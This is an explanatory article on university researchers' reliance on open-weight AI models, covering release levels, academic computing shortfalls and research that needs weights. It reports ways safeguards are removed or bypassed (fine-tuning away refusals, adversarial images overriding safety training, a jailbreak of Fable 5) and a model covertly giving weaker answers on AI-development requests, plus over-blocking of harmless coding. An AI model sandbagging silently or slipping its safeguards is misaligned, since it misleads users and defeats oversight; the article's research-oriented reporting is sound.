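# Academic researchers' dependence on open AI models and their judgements of release restrictions

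## What open models are and why universities have a stake in them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the developer's help. University researchers rely on these models for much of their work because they have far less computing power than AI companies and could rarely train a comparable model themselves.

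Some governments and AI laboratories have considered release restrictions, rules or policies that limit who may obtain a model's weights or the methods behind it. The usual reason is that a capable, freely available model could help people do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks. Governments ask academics, among other experts, to judge that risk, and many academics would be unable to continue some of their research if the restrictions took effect.

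### How developers make a model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers published nearly every step of its construction. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released it in November 2025. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), describes how the model was built and has co-authors at the University of Washington, Stanford, Princeton and several other universities.

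The larger version has 32 billion weights. Its training began with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Olmo 3's text came to 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. Pretraining took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs, and then 35 days on 1,024. Two more short stages produced a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not dependably follow instructions.

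Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on examples of good answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Fine-tuning took about nine days, partly because they had to repeat each stage with different settings. The whole process took about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure covers little more than one run of a finished training recipe and excludes the research that might have changed it.

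Someone who downloads Olmo 3 skips nearly all of this. At ordinary precision each weight takes up two bytes, so 32 billion weights fill about 64 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model needs roughly a fifth more memory than the weights alone, or about 77 gigabytes in this case. That just fits on one Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory that cost around $25,000 when the paper was written. A laboratory can then fine-tune the model for its own purposes, and some methods need much less memory and time than retraining every weight.

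A researcher can also use an open model without downloading it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement links to the weights and training code, and also to a demonstration page and an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model hosted by someone else. A researcher who uses an API needs no GPU. If there is a charge, it depends on the amount of text. The host chooses what to return, normally the model's answer and little about how the model arrived at it.

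### From closed to open-source

Olmo 3 is unusual in offering all of these routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that international experts prepared for policymakers, sets out seven levels of release. The table below follows that scale, with *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model family, as the example for the last level.

| What the developer makes available | Example | What an outsider can do |
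| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model |
| An app or website | Midjourney v7 | Type requests and look at the results |
| An API | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Send requests by program and build software on the answers |
| An API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Also train a variant on new data, within the developer's limits |
| Weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Run the model privately, keep that version for good, inspect its internals, retrain it |
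| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) | Also study how the training produced the model |
| Weights, data and code, under a free licence | Apertus 1.5 | Also rebuild the model, change any part of it and share the result for any purpose |

The first four rows are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, if at all. The last three are open-weight models, and only the bottom row is open-source. People often misleadingly call any model with downloadable weights "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires in version 1.0 of its AI definition that developers also supply the code behind the weights and information about the training data. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions.

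In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six open-source models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest has 375 billion weights, and few university groups could run it on their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues separate release from access for this reason. They calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight H100 GPUs at reduced precision, which cost more than $200,000, or eleven at full precision, which cost more than $300,000, not including servers. Academics mostly use models with about 7 to 70 billion weights, which run on one GPU or a small cluster.

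For researchers, the largest step in the table is from an API with fine-tuning to downloadable weights. An API provider can monitor users, limit their requests, block them, or replace the model with a newer version without notice. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, note that nobody can replicate a finding about a closed model once its developer has withdrawn the version used. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise social scientists to start with small, open models, mainly for replicability. A sociologist who sorts thousands of interview transcripts with a model on her own computer can run the same model again in five years, and she doesn't have to send the transcripts to anyone else.

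### Why release is contentious

Developers permanently lose this control when they publish weights. In July 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, examined whether the government should restrict open weights and gave the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral AI had released that model over BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another, so there was no central site from which to delete it. A central site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already saved. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it.

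Outsiders can also study and change an open-weight model as they please. This freedom makes open weights valuable to universities, and it is also the main source of the added danger. Developers fine-tune their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with the same technique that others use to adapt the model to an under-resourced minority language or to medical note-taking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Filters outside the model offer even less protection, because users can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators test an open-weight model after deliberately fine-tuning it for harm. It also lists the safety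 research that these models make possible among their benefits.

Closed models also have weaknesses. Users can trick them into giving forbidden answers with clever wording, and thieves could steal their weights, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, and it matters more as open models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

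Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools, including closed models. A model that gives instructions for an attack may add little risk if a search engine finds the same instructions, though a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

### Published methods

Universities depend on other developers for published methods as well as weights. These methods include the papers, training recipes and code from which a reader can learn how someone built a model. A training recipe specifies the training data, its order, and the settings of the training program. Companies that release a model's weights often keep its recipe private.

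Not knowing how a model was trained can spoil an experiment. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading public research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. If that data already contained the test questions, the model may do better on the test whatever the researchers reward it for, and random rewards can then appear to work as well as correct ones. Researchers can't rule this out without seeing the data. Pythia, a family of models, became popular with academics because it allowed such checks. The non-profit group EleutherAI published it in 2023 with its training recipe and intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), which presents a successor from Ai2, mentions that Pythia has been used to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities.

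A small group with a good enough recipe can sometimes do without other people's weights. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pretrained a model of 2 billion weights from scratch in *Puro-2B*. They used Alibaba's published Qwen3 architecture, mostly public datasets and consumer RTX 5090 GPUs. The best version cost under $6,900 in computing and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on their tests. By the same accounting, reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger model with a public recipe, would cost about $719,000.

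Luo and colleagues controlled the whole of pretraining, so they could run an experiment that is impossible with a downloaded model. They trained two copies of a half-trained model on the same further data, shuffled for one and ordered from lower to higher quality for the other, with a matching change to the end of training. The second copy did better at school mathematics, and it kept its lead after both had the same fine-tuning.

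The project used GPU time donated by an investment firm, which most poor laboratories cannot count on, and a model of this size is far behind the leading systems. Still, a rule against releasing the weights of powerful models would hardly affect a project like this one, while a rule against publishing training methods could end it. A professor might therefore reasonably accept the first rule and oppose the second.

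### Dependence, influence and error

Academics assess the dangers of releasing open models while depending on those models for their work. Critics who point this out tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence.

Surveys of papers, hardware and budgets can settle whether academic researchers depend on open models, and there is already considerable evidence that they do. Miller and colleagues examined 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights, and nearly 90% had at least one author at an academic institution. That share is high partly because academics publish more than companies do, and it doesn't show how much academic work would stop without open models. Researchers who only send questions to a model and record the answers, for example, could easily switch to a closed one.

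Another claim is that this dependence influences researchers' judgement. A material stake is what a person stands to gain or lose in work, money or career from a decision. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. Showing that researchers have a stake does not show that they reason this way. Suppose academics who work with open models every day are less worried about them than other experts are. Their stake might explain it, but so might their knowledge, if daily use has taught them how little the models can do, or their prior beliefs, if people who already believed in openness were the most likely to choose this work. Separating these explanations would require, for example, comparing researchers with similar expertise and different stakes, or following the same people as their dependence changes. The comparison should also include companies that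 sell access to closed models. They have an interest in keeping weights private, and Miller and colleagues cite revenue and competition among their reasons for limiting what APIs allow.

The last claim, that the academics' judgement is wrong, does not follow from either of the others. Suppose a professor whose laboratory runs on open models argues that a particular release would add little to what criminals can already do. Testing what people can do with and without the model would show whether she is right, and her dependence on open models has no bearing on the result. Her stake matters more to a legislator who cannot follow the technical argument and has to decide whom to trust. It gives him a reason to put less weight on her word and to look for someone with the same knowledge and less to lose, but it does not give him a reason to think that the model is dangerous.

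## How far university computing falls short of industry's

Academic AI researchers typically have a handful of GPUs, while the companies behind the best-known models use tens of thousands at once. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) mentions that xAI was training its Grok model on a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs.

### How many GPUs an academic can use

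*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 312 people in natural language processing (NLP) in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT appeared. About a quarter worked in industry. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, which together made up about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Among all respondents, 57.4% said that in the previous year a lack of computing power had stopped them from running an experiment that mattered to one of their projects.

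Lee and colleagues did not find a clear gap between universities and companies, though their survey is often cited as evidence of one. They sorted respondents into students, postdocs, professors, and researchers at small and at large companies. An overall test indicated that the groups differed, but no pair of groups differed significantly. Professors and researchers at large companies came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.083, when the correction for ten comparisons required a value below 0.005). Lee and colleagues attributed industry's advantage to a few extreme cases, about 6% of respondents. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the two sectors were equal, because the groups were small and respondents within them had anywhere from almost no GPUs to 3,000, so the test could have missed even a large difference.

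The most often quoted figure comes from April 2024, when Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024) asked 50 academics, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions what GPUs they could use for a single project. Respondents could typically use four for days at a time. Those with better equipment could keep four for weeks, or use eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs.

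Renting more from a cloud provider was rarely an option, because 85% of respondents had no budget for it. Universities also have good reason to prefer buying, because it can be much cheaper. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But researchers have to queue for shared machines. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, jobs could not run across several machines at once, which limits the size of model that researchers there can train.

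Computing resources also varied widely between universities. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s, a type of gaming card, in one desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national cluster of 10,000 H100s. Because Khandelwal and colleagues found their 50 volunteers by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, "four GPUs" fairly describes a common situation but is a poor estimate of the average.

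Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted a larger and slightly later study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They gathered 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) that eight leading conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract the hardware details from each. Between September and December 2024 they also surveyed 229 first authors, who answered for 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number that the earlier study found by a different method. The mean was about 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

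Only about 17% of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own account for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the author reported using more, often for experiments that never reached the final version. The true median may therefore be somewhat higher than four GPUs. The sample also includes company papers, and researchers plan their projects around the hardware they have, so the median reflects what people managed to publish with, which may be quite different from what they would have liked to use.

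All of this evidence ends in 2024, and more recent writing still relies on it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites the April 2024 survey for academics' access to GPUs, but it has newer figures on research spending from an annual survey of North American computing departments. Median research spending at US departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, though, nearly all the growth was at the highest-spending departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the bottom quarter of departments hardly gained anything. A few universities may be catching up with smaller companies while the rest fall further behind both groups.

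Even the richest universities have far less computing power than the largest companies. Harvard announced in 2023 that it was buying 384 H100 chips, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced 600 and Princeton 300. Klyman and colleagues note that in the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000, more than a thousand times as many. Klyman and colleagues work at Stanford and are arguing for more public investment in academic AI, and the comparison they chose is a striking one. Meta presumably needs many of those chips to run services for its users, and it has far more researchers than Princeton sharing the rest. The gap per researcher must therefore be smaller than a thousandfold, but these sources don't include a measurement of it.

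A university would also have needed to more than triple its GPUs every year since 2022 to keep the same share of the world's AI computing capacity. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025.

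### What four GPUs can train

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 GPU can perform at most about 989 trillion of them per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. Real programs run slower because the GPU spends time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs.

Suppose that a laboratory has four H100s to itself for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that they run at 40% of their peak speed:

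4 GPUs × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Khandelwal and colleagues timed training on academic GPUs and found that, with ordinary settings, it took about six times as long as a calculation from peak speed predicts. Careful tuning made it 4.3 times faster on average. A laboratory might therefore get from under 20% to around 70% of peak speed, depending on how much engineering it does.

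Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The laboratory's run used less than a thousandth of the GPT-4 figure. Its four GPUs would have to run for about 400 years to match GPT-4 and about 10,000 years to match Grok 4. Neither company has published its figure, so Epoch works from the hardware and the length of training where it knows them, otherwise from the model's size and data, and as a last resort from its test scores. Even if the estimates are two or three times too high or too low, a laboratory with four GPUs could not practically match either run.

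Adding GPUs narrows the gap only temporarily, because the compute used to train notable models keeps growing. Allen and Taufer report that it has been doubling roughly every five months. A laboratory that went from four GPUs to 64 would have doubled its capacity four times, which offsets only about twenty months of that growth.

Pretraining is possible at a much smaller scale, however. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long smaller sets of GPUs would take to train the Pythia models. The version with one billion weights originally took 64 GPUs three days. With current software and careful settings, four A100s could reproduce it in 18 days, using less than half as much GPU time. A computer with two RTX 3090s, which costs about $4,000, would need 108 days. Four H100s could train the 6.9-billion-weight version in 69 days. They extrapolated these times from a few training steps without completing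 the runs, and the estimates don't allow for crashes or for sharing the machine with other users.

A budget of 100 days on four H100s is therefore enough to pretrain one model of about seven billion weights to the standard of 2023. One model is seldom enough for a scientific result. Testing whether a change in the training data helps takes at least one run with the change and one without, plus further runs to check that the difference was not luck. The researchers Hao and colleagues surveyed reported a median project length of 123 days, so even a single run would take up most of a typical project. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took more than 40,000 GPU-days to pretrain, which would take about 28 years on four of the same GPUs.

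Small models are getting cheaper, and a professor with a modest grant could pretrain one the size of Luo and colleagues' Puro-2B. But a model that small can't show her how the larger models that companies now sell behave, because some abilities and problems appear only at larger sizes. To study those, she needs someone else's weights, or at least access to someone else's API.

### From pretraining to adapting company models

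Universities used to build many of the field's largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers built 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights that appeared in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

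Industry's lead is larger still in the latest counts. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities made one. Companies and universities made another five together, and the remaining two came from other organisations. Allen and Taufer count no purely academic models for 2024, and Klyman and colleagues count 15 for 2023. All these counts draw on Epoch's database, which its curators keep adding to, so a difference of one or two between years means little. The 2025 count uses a February 2026 snapshot, and there is no comparable total yet for 2026.

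Epoch counts a model as "notable" if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations or had historical importance. The first criterion favours whoever can afford the largest training run, and a small model that taught researchers something useful may never enter the list. Still, the change since 2023 is too large for the definition to explain.

Universities still produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The two figures are compatible because most AI papers do not present a large new model. Among the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 48.7% were mainly about running trained models and 36.1% about fine-tuning or otherwise adapting them. Only 13.3% were mainly about pretraining, and these used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Similarly, between 70% and 80% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their GPUs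 for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% did any pretraining, always with models of less than a billion weights.

Researchers have an obvious reason to download a pretrained model, since fine-tuning it takes far less computing than pretraining one. Pretraining RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook published in 2019, took about 1,000 GPUs for one day. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who downloads its large version can fine-tune it on a standard language task with about 400,000 training sentences in roughly seven minutes on one gaming GPU.

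Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate the shift with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, giving researchers at other institutions a new subject to study. BERT quickly became the standard model against which NLP researchers compared their own, and studying how it worked grew into a small field called "BERTology". The number of papers about BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

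Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for the effect across the 25 largest areas of machine learning, by counting words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. In language modelling it fell by 2.76%. This fits the view that rising costs push academics out, but companies may instead have moved into the areas with the most commercial promise and spent more on compute there for that reason. The measure also counts a paper that a professor writes with a colleague at Google as a loss to academia, although the collaboration may have given her access to better machines.

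University departments also rarely employ engineers who can divide a training run between hundreds of GPUs and repair it when a machine fails. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that some academics are happy to leave this work to companies. Making an existing type of model slightly better by enlarging it is worth a great deal to a business but may offer little that is new to a scientist. Some of the move away from pretraining is therefore a matter of preference, and these academics would not return to it even if they had the GPUs.

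Lee and colleagues wrote that many researchers could only fine-tune models, and only if a developer had published the weights. They observed that companies were already keeping many recent models private. Of their respondents, 76% said that their work would benefit if developers released small versions of new models along with the large ones.

### Computing power and publication

The evidence that researchers with more GPUs publish more and better papers is weaker than the complaints suggest. When Lee and colleagues asked people how often they felt the community would have valued their work more if they had had more resources, 34.3% said often or always and 31.4% said rarely or never.

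Hao and colleagues looked at what happened to actual papers. In their abstract, they claim only that greater computing power goes with more citations and with national funding, and that it does not correlate strongly with whether researchers work at a university or a company. They go further in the introduction, where they link access to GPUs with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, and in the conclusion, where they claim that greater GPU power makes publication in leading venues more likely.

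The results support the abstract better. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes the papers it rejects, so Hao and colleagues could compare accepted and rejected papers only there. On average, the rejected papers had fewer authors and used fewer GPUs, but the two groups overlapped so much that Hao and colleagues call the distributions "very similar". Knowing how many GPUs a team had would have helped very little in predicting whether ICLR would accept its paper.

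The pattern is clearer for citations. They correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs but more strongly with total processing power, which also accounts for each GPU's speed. Papers had a mean of 40 citations but a median of eight, so a few highly cited papers can raise an institution's average considerably.

Neither correlation shows that GPUs cause success. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that institutional resources, reputation and researchers' networks probably play a part, and they do not control for reputation. A well-known department attracts strong students, wins large grants, buys more GPUs and gets more citations partly because people recognise the names on its papers, which would produce the same correlation even if the GPUs made no difference. Success could also lead to more GPUs, since a laboratory with several well-cited papers finds it easier to raise money for hardware.

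A better test would follow the same laboratories before and after they gained access to more computing power. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource could provide such a test if they had more good applicants than they could serve and chose among them by lottery.

Accepted papers also don't show which projects people gave up. A student with four GPUs who wants to study how a model acquires a certain skill during pretraining will probably choose another topic. She may publish just as many papers, but nobody at her university will study her original question, and comparing accepted and rejected papers would not detect that loss. Some conferences try to reduce this effect. COLM, a conference on language modelling, asks its reviewers to bear in mind that most researchers cannot run large experiments, and to take a chance on results from small experiments that may not hold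 at a larger scale.

### Researchers who leave for industry

In 2011, new PhDs in AI were about equally likely to take a job in a university or a company. Nearly a decade later, roughly seven in ten were choosing companies. More recent figures complicate the conclusion many people drew from this, that academia was losing its talent. The table gives Stanford HAI's figures from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The last column is industry's share of the new PhDs who took a job in one of the three sectors.

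| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 48% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Industry's share of graduates has fallen since 2022, which Stanford HAI sees as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain". The share fell because universities hired nearly twice as many graduates in 2024 as in 2022, while companies hired almost the same number. Some of the academic jobs may be temporary, and some of these graduates may move to companies later.

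The figures also cover only new graduates. Losing an established professor is probably more serious for a university, because the professor takes a research programme and often some students along. Klyman and colleagues report that the net flow of talent from academia to industry has doubled in recent years. They believe access to computing power contributed, because it determines how large an experiment a researcher can run.

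Pay is as plausible an explanation as computing for why researchers leave universities for industry. Klyman and colleagues put the average American computer science professor's earnings at $113,000 a year, against $335,000 in total compensation for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. This exaggerates what a typical person would gain by moving, since it compares professors across all of computer science with some of the best-paid specialists in one area. But a company that offers a researcher three times the salary usually offers thousands of GPUs as well, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which of the two persuaded her.

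Departures to industry could also increase the share of remaining academics who depend on open models, if those who most want to train large models are the most likely to leave. Researchers who join a leading AI company can work on its own models and have much less need for published weights.

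## The research and teaching that need downloadable weights

Academics can use a closed model if they only need to send it questions and record its answers, but other projects are impossible without the weights. Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read several hundred papers to identify these projects.

### What researchers do with weights

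They chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers, 557 in total, and checked how the researchers had used the model. Of these, 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 required the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates that appeared under more than one family. For comparison, they checked about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found 137 that had used one.

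Miller and colleagues sorted the work into eight uses. Five are impossible without the weights, two are possible only in a limited form through an API, and prompting, which means sending a model text and studying its replies, works equally well with the weights or through an API.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Example | Possible with a closed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Ohio State University researchers trained several models on chemistry data, and one then beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks | Partly |
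| Examining a model's internals | 27% | Researchers tracked changes in the weights during training to find which data had influenced the model's behaviour | Partly |
| Compression | 27% | Nvidia researchers shrank a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion | No |
| Modifying the design | 16% | University researchers changed how GPT-2 draws on earlier text, so that it ran faster and used less memory | No |
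| Continued pretraining | 8% | Researchers trained Llama 2 further on a large collection of medical articles and guidelines | No |
| Combining models | 8% | Cairo University researchers joined an image model to a language model to draft reports on chest X-rays | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Researchers ran a compressed version of Llama 3 on a laptop and a phone | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Researchers tested how well 26 open and closed models write code | Yes |

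The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

The figure of 258 out of 557 is not the proportion of research that depends on open weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. Many of the other papers they dropped mentioned a model without using it. The sample is also somewhat dated, since its newest models came out in April 2024. A few of the papers might not need weights today. After Miller and colleagues read them, OpenAI's fine-tuning service began to offer direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

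Academics dominate the sample, probably because they publish more, so it cannot show that universities need open models more than companies do. It omits, for example, a company engineer who fine-tunes Llama for a customer without publishing the work. Even so, half of the papers had at least one author at a company, and 35% had authors from both a company and a university.

The papers on closed models were much more uniform. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted them in some way, and none fine-tuned them. Miller and colleagues searched separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model and found eight, all of which used OpenAI's older GPT-3 family.

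### What an API user cannot do

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer transforms long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next. The last step assigns a probability to every possible next token. An API user normally sees only the output token.

One paper in the CSET sample shows why the layers matter. Researchers in Singapore wanted to make Llama 2 and Mistral models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. They identified several layers that were critical to safe behaviour and edited them. In tests, the edited models resisted jailbreaks and still performed well on harmless prompts.

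A researcher with only API access to a closed model could do just part of the last step. She could send jailbreaks and count how often they worked, but she couldn't identify the layers involved. She also couldn't change a layer and repeat the test, as the Singapore group did to learn that those layers affected the results.

Security researchers often need the internals too. In another paper, researchers used them to design images that controlled the output of models that process both images and text, with a success rate of over 80%. One image made a model ignore its safety training, and another extracted information from the conversation. Researchers who know the weights can calculate which small changes to an image will push the model towards a chosen answer, instead of having to guess.

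The need for downloadable weights is less clear in fine-tuning, because some companies sell it. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton developed a simpler reward function, the formula that scores a model's answers during training and so determines how its weights change. They used it to fine-tune two open models and reported that it worked better than existing methods. They also claimed that one of the resulting models was the strongest with eight billion weights at the time.

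The researchers could not have begun this work with OpenAI's fine-tuning service as it stood in June 2025, because it had no way to enter a new formula. Users could upload a file of up to 512 megabytes, or request a higher limit, and choose one of three training methods. They could adjust three settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and watch three measures of progress. The researchers also could not have compared their method fairly with its rivals, because that requires training the same starting model with each method while keeping everything else equal.

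A fine-tuning API is good enough when researchers want to know how a model behaves after training and don't need to control the training itself. Researchers used one to show that a handful of harmful examples could undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and that training on 50,000 ordinary examples also weakened them, even though nobody intended it. Others found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. They needed only 3,600 examples, and they found the same failure in GPT-3 and in an open model, Llama 1. An API occasionally leaves a gap in an otherwise successful study. Researchers who trained GPT-3.5 to plan a self-driving car's movements couldn't measure the model's own response time, so they couldn't say whether it was fast enough for real traffic.

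Confidential data, such as a sociologist's interviews, is safer with a downloaded model because API providers may keep what they receive. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI keeps deleted prompts for 30 days, and Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for one of its newest models in 2026. Sociologists do not yet depend much on any kind of model, though. Stoltz and colleagues cite a survey in which sociologists who used these tools used them mainly to check grammar, rephrase text, or write and debug code.

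### Closed models that change or disappear

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that many published experiments relied on. (OpenAI now sells a different product, a coding agent, under the same name.) After researchers protested, OpenAI said they could apply to keep using the model through its researcher access programme. Some projects could then continue, but OpenAI still decided who could check the published results and for how long.

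A closed model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between versions. A model might have become better or worse at arithmetic, or only started to phrase its answers differently. Nobody can now check this with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has retired both of the GPT-3.5 versions compared.

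Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is an unusually direct example of how such changes can affect AI research. Fortune (2026) reported on a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. According to that paragraph, when Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as help building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would give a weaker answer without telling the user. A researcher comparing several models on this kind of work would have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. After a public outcry, Anthropic kept the limits but apologised and promised to make them visible, in a statement to WIRED quoted by Willison (2026).

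On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The National Law Review notes that the Commerce Department imposed it by an unpublished letter, no part of which appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

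The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models that the order did not affect. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could test it. The government exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

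The order probably interrupted few academic experiments, because the models were only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. But it would have covered a foreign doctoral student at an American university, and neither she nor Anthropic could have known when it would end. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The same coding test could therefore give different scores in early June and early July.

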